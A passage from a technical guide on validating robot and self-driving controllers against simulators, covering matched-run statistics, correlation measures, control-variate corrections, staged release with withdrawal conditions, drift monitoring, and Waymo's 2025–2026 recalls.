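6. State the conditions in which the simulator's predictions held up.

A team that chooses scenarios after seeing the simulated results can easily bias the study unintentionally. For instance, if it picks only scenarios that the controller failed in simulation, it can find false alarms but not cases where the controller passes in simulation and fails in reality. Drawing scenarios at random from the operating domain avoids this bias. If the team adds especially hard scenarios, it should report those results separately.

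*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) is a good example of such a study. The researchers placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned it with a 3D camera and loaded the scan into a simulator called Habitat. Nine trained controllers each drove a small wheeled robot on five trips through each of three obstacle layouts, making each trip three times. This gave 405 physical runs, which took 40.5 hours, and 405 matching simulated runs, which took less than a minute.

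The researchers also checked how accurately they could measure the robot's position. A run counted as a success if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal. Their laser-based system located the robot to within about 7 centimetres on average, whereas the robot's own wheel and motion sensors were off by about 40. If they had used those sensors to judge success, they would have misjudged many of the physical runs and blamed the simulator for the mismatch.

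Repeating the runs matters because physical machines don't do exactly the same thing twice. Suppose the warehouse robot gets through a cluttered aisle 80% of the time, and the simulator reproduces that rate perfectly. One physical run and one simulated run will still give different verdicts

$$0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8 = 32\%$$

of the time. Two physical runs would disagree just as often. A team that ran each scenario once might reject a perfect simulator, so it should compare the disagreement between simulation and reality with the disagreement among physical repeats.

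In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues reduced this noise in two ways when they paired real and simulated runs of a robot arm. Some controllers use random numbers to choose their movements, so the researchers gave them the same random seed in both runs. For each physical starting position, they also simulated 20 positions within a 2-centimetre square and averaged the scores. Simulated repeats need few resources, so most teams can do this.

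### Counting the verdicts

The simplest way to compare matched runs is to count the four possible combinations of verdicts. Here are invented results for 50 aisles:

| | Robot passed | Robot failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulator passed** | 38 | 6 (false confidence) |
| **Simulator failed** | 2 (false alarms) | 4 |

Overall agreement is a poor measure whenever failures are rare. The verdicts agree in 42 of the 50 aisles, or 84%, but a broken simulator that passed the robot in every aisle would have agreed in 80%, because the robot succeeded in 40 aisles.

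Two other figures are more useful. The simulator missed six of the ten physical failures, and the robot failed in six (14%) of the 44 aisles that the simulator passed. The 14% matters most to someone reading a clean simulation record, because it estimates how often a simulated pass is wrong. With only 44 passes, the true share could be from about 6% to 27%.

Suppose instead that the robot had passed all 50 aisles both in simulation and in reality. By the rule of three, as many as 6% of simulated passes could still be wrong. The study also wouldn't have tested whether the simulator can predict a failure, since there were none. Some scenarios therefore need to be hard enough for the robot to fail.

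Pass/fail results don't record how the controller carried out each run. In one task from *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robot arms, the arm puts a spoon into a bowl. According to the paper, the controller succeeded in 100% of the physical runs and 80% of the simulated ones, but in different ways. The two success rates are fairly close, but if the arm moves differently in simulation, a small change in the task could widen the gap between them.

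### Comparing the paths

To compare how two runs went, engineers can measure the distance between the physical and simulated machines at each moment and take the average:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t-\tilde{x}_t\rVert.$$

Here $x_t$ is the physical machine's position at step $t$, $\tilde{x}_t$ is the simulated one's, and $T$ is the number of steps. Path distance can reveal a problem before the problem changes any pass-or-fail result. If the simulated robot always clears shelves by 30 centimetres and the physical one by 8, both pass every run, but the physical robot is much closer to a crash.

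The average can mislead in both directions, though. A robot that follows exactly the right path two seconds late will have a large $D$ but may do no harm. One that stays within a centimetre of the simulated path for a minute, then clips a shelf, will have a small $D$. It helps to also report the smallest clearance from an obstacle.

Simulators can rank robot controllers more accurately when the simulated robot's movements match the real robot's more closely. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built a set of simulated test scenes called SIMPLER for two common robot arms. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the simulated joints until the gripper followed nearly the same path as the real one. They then tried two settings that matched the path less closely on one task, picking up a drinks can. The simulator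 ranked a group of controllers less accurately as the path error grew. Three settings and one task are limited evidence, but few studies check this link.

### Comparing several controllers

A team often has several controllers and wants to know whether the best one in simulation will also be the best in reality. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation between their simulated and real success rates. If controller $i$ has a simulated success rate $S_i$ and a real one $R_i$, the correlation is

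$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2\,\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}},$$

where the bars mark averages. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and about 0 if the simulated rates give no linear indication of the real ones.

When Kadian and colleagues used the settings from a 2019 robot-navigation competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all of the nine controllers succeeded in almost every simulated run, but their physical success rates varied widely. One reason was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, which the controllers had learned to use to take shortcuts, while the physical robot's bump sensors made it stop.

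The researchers then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. With sliding off and no random error, the correlation rose to 0.844. On a second score, which also rewards short routes, five of the 36 pairs of controllers were in the wrong order, down from nine.

Turning off sliding was clearly right, because the physical robot doesn't slide. But the 0.844 is probably too high, since Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine controllers and room they used for the reported result. They also suspect that their model of movement errors was wrong, because leaving it out worked best. A fair test of the improved simulator would need new controllers and another room.

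A correlation estimated from only nine controllers is also imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844, and about −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18.

According to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), correlation can also be unstable when the controllers have similar real success rates, and it doesn't directly measure whether the simulator ranks them correctly. Rank correlation does measure this, but it doesn't account for how much the misranked controllers differ in real success rate.

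Li and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the size of the mistake into account. For each pair of controllers, the rank violation is

$$V_{ij} = \begin{cases}|R_i-R_j| & \text{if the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They take each controller's largest violation and average these over all the controllers. Zero is a perfect score.

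For example, suppose that controllers A, B and C succeed in 90%, 85% and 40% of real runs. The rank correlation is 0.5 whether a simulator swaps A and B or swaps B and C. Swapping A and B hardly matters, and the average violation is 0.03. Swapping B and C could lead a team to choose a controller that fails most of the time, and the average violation is 0.30. In the hard scenario in Munich, where the simulator ranked the two driving systems in the wrong order, the violation was 0.5.

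### A good correlation with the wrong failure rate

Both correlation and rank violation can be perfect when the simulated failure rates are badly wrong. Consider four invented controllers:

| Controller | Real failure rate | Simulated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 15% |
| C | 20% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 5% |

The correlation is exactly 1 and the rank violation is 0, even though every controller fails twice as often in reality as in simulation. If the simulated rate is $S_i=a+bR_i$, with $b$ positive, then $S_i-\bar S=b(R_i-\bar R)$. Subtracting the mean removes $a$, and $b$ cancels between the numerator and denominator of $r$. Correlation therefore can't show that a simulator halves every failure rate.

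For example, Li and colleagues tested three controllers on opening and closing drawers, using seven combinations of techniques to make the simulated images look more realistic. Five combinations had the same rank violation, 0.087, but their gaps between simulated and real success ranged from 20 to 33 percentage points. Even the best combination, with a violation of 0.05, had a gap of 14 points.

That may not matter for their purpose. They wanted a quick way to tell whether a change improves a controller, and they stress that they don't aim to replace physical testing. A team deciding whether to release a controller also needs to know how often it will fail, because an improved controller can still have one crash a week. The team should look at the difference between the simulated and real failure rates, with an uncertainty interval around that difference.

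### Recent results for robot arms

Much of the recent work tests trained robot-arm controllers, which roboticists call policies. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated results with 752 physical trials from an existing programme in which robots picked up objects. *WorldComposer* (2026) tested four controllers on three tasks at several levels of difficulty. *X2Real* copied a physical test booth, including its lights, objects and robots, and tested a controller that had never trained on simulated data.

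| Study | What it compared | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Six controllers on three kinds of task | 0.92 on average |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Picking up objects | 0.96 |
| *WorldComposer* | Four controllers on three tasks | 0.91 |
| *X2Real* | General handling tasks | 0.96 |
| *X2Real* | All tasks | 0.74 |

These figures are much better than the 0.18 that Kadian and colleagues started with, and they are strong evidence that simulation can predict some things about real robots. In *WorldComposer*, the simulated success rates are also close to the real ones, which a high correlation alone wouldn't guarantee.

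However, the correlation depends heavily on which tasks a study includes. In *X2Real*, adding the harder-to-match tasks lowers it from 0.96 to 0.74. *X2Real* still calls the simulator adequate, based on a correlation of 0.84 for a score that gives credit for partial progress. That correlation may be adequate for comparing research prototypes, but the paper doesn't tie it to a particular decision. *MolmoSpaces* also found positive correlations for opening and closing things, but with fewer physical trials and larger error bars.

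Mixing easy and hard conditions can also raise the correlation between simulated and real scores. Badithela and colleagues tested one controller on dozens of objects from four starting positions, one of which was much harder than the others. The correlation was 0.59 across all four positions but −0.05 without the hard one, so the simulated scores reflected little more than the difference between the hard position and the easy ones.

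How well a simulator predicts real results can also depend on the controller. *AutoEval* (2025) compared SIMPLER's predictions with physical runs and found that they sometimes matched well. But a controller called Open-π0 did very poorly at putting a simulated aubergine in a sink and often succeeded with a real one, so a team that trusted the simulator would have discarded a good controller. Li and colleagues had already noticed that some controllers were much more sensitive than others to how the simulated scene looked.

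Li and colleagues tested one such observation on a real robot. In simulation, a controller called Octo-Base succeeded in 29.3% of runs with one set of colours on the robot arm and in none with another, while a second controller was less affected. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two. Correctly predicting an effect that nobody has yet measured is stronger evidence for a simulator than matching results its builders already had.

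Physical trials are the bottleneck in all of these studies. *AutoEval* describes robots that reset their test scenes and detect whether they succeeded, which cut the human time needed by more than 99%. This works for a robot arm at a table but not for a crashed car, which a team can't reset automatically.

The evidence is less developed for learned simulators that generate video of what a robot would see. Badithela and colleagues like that an engineer can create a scene from a text description or a photograph, but warn that these simulators can invent things and get the physics wrong. In 2025 they still listed measuring how well the simulators' results match physical runs as future work.

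### Correcting many simulated runs with a few matched ones

A simulator that gives the wrong failure rate can still help estimate the real rate, if the team has run some of the same scenarios both in simulation and physically. The method, called control variates, uses the simulator's results to correct for luck in which scenarios the team tested physically.

In the earlier table, the robot passed 80% of the 50 aisles in real tests and 88% in simulation. Suppose the team then simulates another 5,000 aisles, and the robot passes only 85% of them. The 50 aisles seem to have been easier than usual, so the team should lower its estimate of the robot's real success rate.

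To work out by how much, let $F$ be the outcome of a physical run and $G$ the outcome of the matching simulated run, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Let $\bar F$ and $\bar G$ be the averages over $n$ matched runs, and $\bar G'$ the average over $k$ further simulated runs. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \bar F-\beta\,(\bar G-\bar G'),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. If the matched and additional scenarios come from the same mixture, $\bar G$ and $\bar G'$ have the same expected value. The correction is then zero on average, so the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly biased.

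The remaining task is to choose $\beta$ so that the estimate varies as little as possible. When $k$ is very large, $\bar G'$ hardly varies, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(F)-2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G)\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives $\beta=\mathrm{Cov}(F,G)/\mathrm{Var}(G)$. Putting this back into the expression gives

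$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the physical and simulated outcomes.

In the example, the covariance is $0.76-0.80\times0.88=0.056$ and the variance of $G$ is $0.88\times0.12=0.106$, so $\beta$ is about 0.53. The estimate drops by $0.53\times3$, or 1.6 points, from 80% to 78.4%.

The next table shows how much precision the method adds with 50 physical runs, a success rate of 80% and far more simulated runs than physical ones. The last column gives the number of physical runs needed for the same precision without simulation.

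| Correlation $\rho$ | Standard error | Equivalent physical runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 points | 50 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 points | 67 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 points | 263 |

A correlation of 0.5 improves the estimate only as much as 17 extra real runs would. In the 50 aisles the correlation is 0.43, which reduces the standard error from 5.7 points to 5.1. The gain is smaller when the number of simulated runs is limited. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that $\rho^2$ must then be multiplied by $k/(k+n)$, where $k$ is the number of additional simulated runs and $n$ is the number of real runs. With 50 additional simulated runs, a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the standard error only to 4.4 points.

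The $\rho$ in this formula is the correlation between two outcomes of the same scenario, for one controller. The correlations in the previous section are across controllers or tasks, and they tend to be much higher because averaging many runs removes most of the random variation. A team therefore can't use the 0.96 from *MolmoSpaces* in this formula.

Chance limits $\rho$, even for a perfect simulator. Suppose the robot succeeds 95% of the time in half of the aisles and 65% of the time in the rest. If the simulator has the same probabilities, but its random variation is independent of the robot's, the correlation between single runs is only 0.14. Averaging many simulated runs of each aisle raises it to 0.38, but no higher, because no simulator can predict which way a particular wheel will slip.

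### When the correction fails

The physical scenarios have to be a random sample of the conditions the team cares about, and the additional simulated scenarios must come from the same mix of conditions. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real test data often over-represent interesting or dangerous situations. If the additional simulated aisles happen to be easier than the matched ones, the correction will raise the estimate, and running more of them won't fix this. The matched runs also have to use the current version of the controller.

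The method doesn't work if the robot passes every physical run. $F$ then never varies, so its covariance with $G$ is zero and the correction disappears. The formula gives a standard error of zero, which is absurd, so the team has to go back to the rule of three and its few physical runs. Control variates can improve an estimate of a common failure, but they can't turn millions of clean simulated hours into evidence about a rare one.

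Luo and colleagues also point out that their method estimates averages and may miss dangerous extremes. They had 138 recordings of a car driving through intersections, each with a matching simulation, and 781 additional simulated drives. Their best result was for an average, the mean distance to the nearest vehicle, where the method reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without simulation, they would have needed 807 physical drives to match that precision.

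The saving is large, but the conditions were favourable. The simulator reconstructed each matched scene from a recording of the real drive, and the same driving software controlled the car both times, so the distances were bound to be similar. A car can also keep a comfortable average distance from other vehicles and still occasionally hit one.

The method barely helped with a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how accurately the robot followed speed commands in 200 matched two-second runs, and simulated 400 more. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.07, and the method reduced the variance of the estimate by about 0.3%.

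They then used 50 of the matched runs to train a program that predicted the physical error from the simulated error and the speed command. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.62 with the physical results. According to the paper, matching this precision without simulation would have taken 38% more physical tests, but that figure seems to leave out the 50 runs used for training. Based on the paper's variances, about 212 ordinary runs would have given the same precision as these 200, which is only 6% more. Much of the improvement may also have come from including the speed command, since the simulated error alone predicted little.

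Badithela and colleagues use a similar correction in a method called SureSim. They take the average simulated score and add the average difference between the physical and simulated scores in the matched runs. This is the same as setting $\beta$ to 1. With plenty of simulated runs, it beats physical testing alone only if

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_G}{2\sigma_F},$$

where $\sigma_F$ and $\sigma_G$ are the standard deviations of the physical and simulated scores. If the two are equal, $\rho$ has to be above 0.5. Averaging repeated simulations reduces $\sigma_G$, which makes the condition easier to meet.

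The researchers tested two controllers on a robot arm, with 60 matched trials in each case:

| Controller and conditions | Correlation | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a single object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Trained on seven objects, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| The same controller, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

For the controller trained on a single object, running 700 more simulations reduced the width of the 90% interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. Further simulations would have helped very little, because the differences between the 60 matched scores limited the precision. This limit is a useful safeguard, because an interval that kept shrinking as simulations were added would eventually become very narrow around a wrong value.

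SureSim's interval is valid for any number of runs, provided all the scenarios come from the same distribution. These tests didn't fully meet this condition, because the physical objects were about 120 items, mostly toy kitchenware, while the additional simulated objects came from an online library. The researchers removed simulated objects without a real counterpart, which helps but can't guarantee that the rest were as easy to pick up as the physical ones.

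Badithela and colleagues also tested the control-variate method that Luo and colleagues used. They used one version of a simulator in place of reality so that they could calculate the right answer. The method's intervals contained that answer less often as they added simulated runs. The method estimates its own variance from the matched runs, and the estimate can be too low when there are few of them. A team with 50 matched runs should therefore be suspicious of a very narrow interval.

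*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) proposes a different use for an imperfect simulator. Before each physical trial, the method uses simulations to bet on whether the result will be above or below the running average, then weights the trial in proportion to the bet. The researchers argue that a simulator can be wrong and still be informative enough for these bets.

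The paper also proves that the weighting helps only if it reduces the variance by more than the square of any bias it introduces. If every trial is equally noisy and the weights are unrelated to the outcomes, the ordinary average is best. For a safety decision, the simpler correction is easier to check.

### Simulators that disagree

All of these comparisons are harder if the simulator gives different results when nothing has changed. *Using simulation*, by Ryan, Fetcher and Imai, describes tests of a self-driving golf cart that controlled its speed using cameras, LiDAR and a neural network that recognised people and vehicles. The simulator could process only about 57 seconds of data in a minute, so it fell further and further behind. Its timing also varied between runs, and the tests weren't repeatable.

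The team tried to line up the sensor data by their time stamps, but this only partly solved the problem. The remaining timing problem made it hard to test software updates, because if a new version failed a scenario that the old one passed, the cause could be the update or the simulator's timing.

Engineers can first check whether the simulator gives repeatable results by running the same scenario 50 times with the same controller and random seed. If the controller passes some runs and fails others, they should find out why before comparing the simulator with anything else. They can still deliberately vary conditions at random, such as the wind in each run, as long as they can replay the variation.

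Results can also vary between simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies in which the same driver-assistance system performed differently in different simulators, and the simulator results differed from reality as well. Li and colleagues, however, repeated two of their tasks in a second simulator and again found a good match with the physical results. Their tasks mostly involved rigid objects, which are comparatively easy to simulate.

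When two simulators disagree about a scenario, at least one of them is wrong, so the scenario is a good candidate for a physical run. Choosing runs this way finds errors efficiently, but the team should keep these runs separate from its random sample, because including them would make the simulator look less accurate than it is.

### Failures that engineers dismiss

Engineers learn to ignore failures when a simulator is unreliable. Suppose a team runs 5,000 scenarios every night and 1% fail because of the simulator's timing, which produces 50 false alarms each morning. The team reruns each failed scenario and ignores the failure if the rerun passes. This removes nearly all the false alarms, but if a real fault makes a scenario fail in one run out of three, the rerun will pass two times out of three, and the team will ignore the fault.

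Faults that depend on timing are especially likely to disappear this way. Physical computers also slow down at times, so a controller that fails when the simulator happens to deliver an image late may also fail when a real image is late.

Some simulated failures are false alarms, as with Open-π0 and the aubergine, so engineers need a fair way to dismiss them. A few successful physical runs aren't enough. If the machine would fail a scenario 20% of the time, it has a 51% chance of passing three runs in a row. The chance of passing every run doesn't fall below 5% until there are 14 runs. When that many runs are too dangerous or expensive, the team can look for the cause of the simulated failure instead. It should record the failure as a false alarm only if it can identify the fault in the simulator, correct it and show that the failure goes away.

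### Deciding what counts as good enough

Published guidance calls for evidence of this kind but leaves the team to decide how much agreement is enough. The University of York's *Using simulation* sets the objective that simulations "provide a representation of the real world sufficient for their use." Whether a representation is sufficient depends on what the team is modelling and why. For instance, a test of the sensing functions needs simulated sensor data that closely match the real data, but may not need a detailed model of how the vehicle moves.

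Ryan and colleagues, whose golf-cart tests are part of the York guidance, divide confidence in a simulator into three parts: the quality of its software, the accuracy of its sensor data, and trust in its results, both positive and negative. Matched runs provide evidence for trusting the results, but they are a weak check on the software because a bug may affect only scenarios that nobody ran physically.

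Unlike the York guidance, the EU's rules for driverless vehicles have legal force. They also require physical tests, so a manufacturer can't satisfy them just by showing a good correlation between simulated and real results. Anyone preparing for approval under these rules or the new UN ones should agree the details with the authority before starting the matched runs, because the authority may want different scenarios.

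The team should state which controller version and conditions its conclusion covers, so that others can tell when it applies. For the warehouse robot, the team might write, "On dry concrete, at up to 2 metres per second, controller version 42 failed 6 of the 44 physical tests it had passed in simulation. We have not tested wet floors, worn wheels or aisles with people in them." On that evidence, the simulator is still useful for finding bugs, but passing in simulation is not enough to justify releasing the robot.

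The team also needs to specify when its conclusion stops applying, because a new version of the simulator can have different errors, and a new controller can respond differently to the same errors, as the robot-arm results show. Repeating all 50 matched runs after every update would be slow, so the team could rerun ten of the most informative scenarios and repeat the whole study if any of their results change.

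## How to release the controller in stages and notice deviations

Even a controller that does well in matched runs will eventually meet conditions that no test contained. Engineers can limit the damage by handing over control gradually, so that something else can still stop the machine when the first surprises occur. Suppose a later version of the warehouse robot's controller has passed its matched runs and is due to replace an older, working controller. The team could release it in four stages.

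| Stage | What it can reveal | Condition for starting | Condition for withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the old controller drives, and the new one's commands go only to a log | Missed obstacles, late commands, conditions nobody simulated | The controller met the agreed standard in matched runs | It misses an obstacle that the old controller avoided |
| Limited authority: the new controller drives at walking pace, and a person or an emergency stop can override it | How the robot responds to the new commands | 500 hours of shadow running, with every serious disagreement explained | An override prevents a collision |
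| Narrow operating domain: the robot drives alone, on dry floors, in aisles without people | Slow faults, such as wear or timing errors that build up | 500 hours without an override that prevented harm | The robot touches something, or leaves its domain without stopping |
| Expansion: the team adds one condition at a time, such as wet floors | Hazards of the new condition | Physical tests in that condition and a clean record in the old domain | A failure in the new condition sends the robot back to the old domain |

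The hours are only examples. By the rule of three, after 500 hours without a harmful event, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per 1,000 hours. That may be acceptable for a slow robot with an emergency stop but not for one that drives alone among people. The team needs more evidence before starting a stage where a failure could do more harm.

Shadow running is safe, but it's an open-loop test on live data. If the old controller always stops two metres from a pallet and the new one would have stopped at 30 centimetres, the log contains no data recorded from 30 centimetres away. Someone also has to judge which controller was right when they disagree, because the old one may have been wrong.

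Giving the controller limited authority tests it in a closed loop, but a supervisor's override can hide failures. When the supervisor stops a robot early, nobody learns whether it would have stopped by itself. Engineers can simulate the next few seconds from the recorded position, but that relies on the simulator again, so it's safer to count doubtful cases as failures. The override also needs a working connection, which DART's operators didn't have.

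Hours are a poor measure of readiness for rare conditions. If the robot meets a blocked aisle once in 200 hours, 1,000 clean hours contain only about five blocked aisles. Five clean encounters are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean encounters. So the team should count encounters with each condition it cares about.

### Comparing predictions with measurements

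The simulator is still useful after release, because engineers can run it beside the machine and check its predictions:

1. Record the robot's measured position and speed, and the command it has just received.
2. Start the simulator from those values and give it the same command.
3. Let the simulator predict where the robot will be a second later.
4. Log the prediction beside the measured position, together with the load, the temperature and the state of the floor.
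5. Restart the simulator from the new measurements and repeat.

Without the restarts, small errors would accumulate, and after a minute the simulated robot might be in a different aisle.

The team can then test the log for drift, a gradual change in the errors. For example, the robot's stopping distance with new brakes might match the prediction on average, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Wear then adds 5 centimetres to the distance. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, an alarm for any stop more than 30 centimetres longer than predicted would take 161 stops on average to go off.

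A cumulative-sum test, which factories use for quality control, is quicker because it adds up small errors. If $e_n$ is the measured distance minus the predicted one at stop $n$, in centimetres, the running total is

$$S_n=\max\left(0,\;S_{n-1}+\frac{e_n}{10}-0.25\right).$$

The total starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds 8. While the brakes are new, each stop lowers the total by 0.25 on average, so it stays fairly close to zero. Once wear has added 5 centimetres, $e_n/10$ averages 0.5 and the total rises by about 0.25 per stop, passing 8 after about 30 stops. Each alarm would go off by mistake about once in 740 stops, so the cumulative test detects the wear more than five times sooner without adding false alarms.

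A team can accidentally disable this test by recalibrating the simulator every month to match the robot. The simulator's predictions then change as the brakes wear, so the errors stay near zero. The team can avoid this by keeping one unchanged copy of the original simulator.

### A normal average with one dangerous condition

Now suppose the brakes are fine, but the cleaners polish part of the floor every Friday. After 10,000 stops, the log contains these errors:

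| Floor | Stops | Average error in stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9,900 | 0 cm |
| Freshly polished | 100 | 60 cm |
| All | 10,000 | 0.6 cm |

If the robot normally stops 50 centimetres short of an obstacle, it will usually hit the obstacle on a polished floor, even though the average error is only 0.6 centimetres. The problem is also hard to see in the standard deviation, which rises only from 10 to 11.6 centimetres. If the team adjusts the simulator to bring the average error to exactly zero, the error on polished floors is still 59.4 centimetres.

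The cumulative test can miss this too. One stop on a polished floor adds about 5.75 to the total, which isn't enough to reach 8 from zero, and the next couple of dozen normal stops bring it back down. The 30-centimetre alarm works much better here. It would go off about 113 times, 100 of them on polished floors. An engineer who looked at each alarm separately might blame a faulty sensor, but grouping the alarms by floor makes the cause obvious.

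That requires logging the state of the floor. If the robot has no sensor for it, engineers can use the cleaning schedule instead. They can also look for anything that the stops with the worst 1% of errors had in common, which may reveal a condition nobody thought to log.

### Faults that feedback corrects

The worn pump described earlier causes no visible error until the controller can't raise its setting any further, and a little arithmetic shows how suddenly that can happen. Suppose the tank needs 70% of a new pump's full flow, and the pump loses two percentage points of its capacity every month. To keep the water level steady after $m$ months, the controller needs a setting of

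$$u=\frac{70\%}{1-0.02m}.$$

The pump setting rises to 78% after five months, 87.5% after ten and 100% after fifteen. The water level stays normal for those fifteen months and then starts to fall. Someone watching only the level would get no warning, whereas an alarm on settings above 85% would go off in the ninth month and leave about six months to replace the pump. A withdrawal condition should therefore cover how hard the controller is driving the machine as well as how well the machine is performing.

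### Waymo on flooded roads and freeways

Waymo's staged release of its robotaxis is on public record, including several retreats to a narrower domain. Most of the details below are Waymo's own account, because they come from recall reports that it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which publishes them.

| Situation | Recall | Vehicles | Incidents reported | Remedy |
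|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software update, completed before the recall |
| Flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 described | Restrictions on where and when cars drive; software fix still in development at filing |
| Freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | At least 13 | Software update, completed 29 June |
| Closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving; software fix still in development at filing |
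| Police directing traffic by hand | November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision described | Software update, completed before the recall |

In the flooding incident on 20 April, the car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The sensors therefore worked at least partly, and the decision to drive on was wrong. Engineers may not need realistic simulated water to test that decision. They could tell the planning software that deep water is ahead and check whether the car stops.

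Waymo's same-day restrictions kept its cars off faster roads when the risk of flooding was high. A withdrawal condition is meant to limit where a system operates in this way until a permanent fix exists. But CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, so the first restrictions may have been too limited.

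Waymo also opened its freeway service gradually. CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area* reports that when the service began in November 2025, only some riders in three areas could use it, and other cities were still in the testing phase. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at Waymo, noted at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. The company had thus recognised both kinds of situation that later led to it losing access to California's freeways.

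NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first failures. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had taken steps to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

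Five entries in one day and seven in another show how fast a fleet running the same software can repeat a mistake. A monthly review of incident rates would be far too slow. A rule suspending freeway driving after a single entry into a closed road could have prevented the five Phoenix entries on 19 April if Waymo already knew about the first one, which is unclear from the filing. Such a rule would also cause many interruptions that turn out to be unnecessary.

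Waymo began installing a software fix on 16 June and resumed some freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last vehicle received the update. The fix was meant to make the cars recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down if they might be inside one. But Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November.

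That makes 11 known incidents in 40 days, compared with at least 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. We can't tell from these counts whether the fix helped, because nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures the cars met in each period. The company had also expanded its California service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, saying they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that had entered a construction zone near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass police vehicles slowing the traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates these incidents to 5 and 6 November. CBS News reports that they happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective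 actions after the May events.

The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, which includes providing evidence that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The ban also covers driverless testing, so Waymo can't collect that evidence by running driverless cars on California freeways. The company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets and told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. In effect, its freeway driving has gone back to the stage where a person can override the controller.

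The other November recall came from a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a weaker source, dates the crash to 8 May and adds that the car stopped as instructed, then moved forward when it could no longer see the officer. If that's right, a good simulated test would hide the officer for a few seconds and check whether the car keeps waiting. The update was complete on 6 November, six months after the reported crash date.

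### School buses and unrecorded near misses

The school-bus fault came from a software update. Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes treated cars waiting behind or opposite a stopped school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The older feature had not caused this problem before the update, which is a good reason to retest existing behaviour after changing a different part of the software.

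Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case, on 22 September, although police hadn't issued a citation for it. Others learned of the problem more by luck. NHTSA opened its first investigation in October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The Austin school district had received no reports from its bus drivers, and found the violations only when it reviewed video from cameras on the buses' stop arms, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't appear in crash statistics, so without the cameras the district might still not know.

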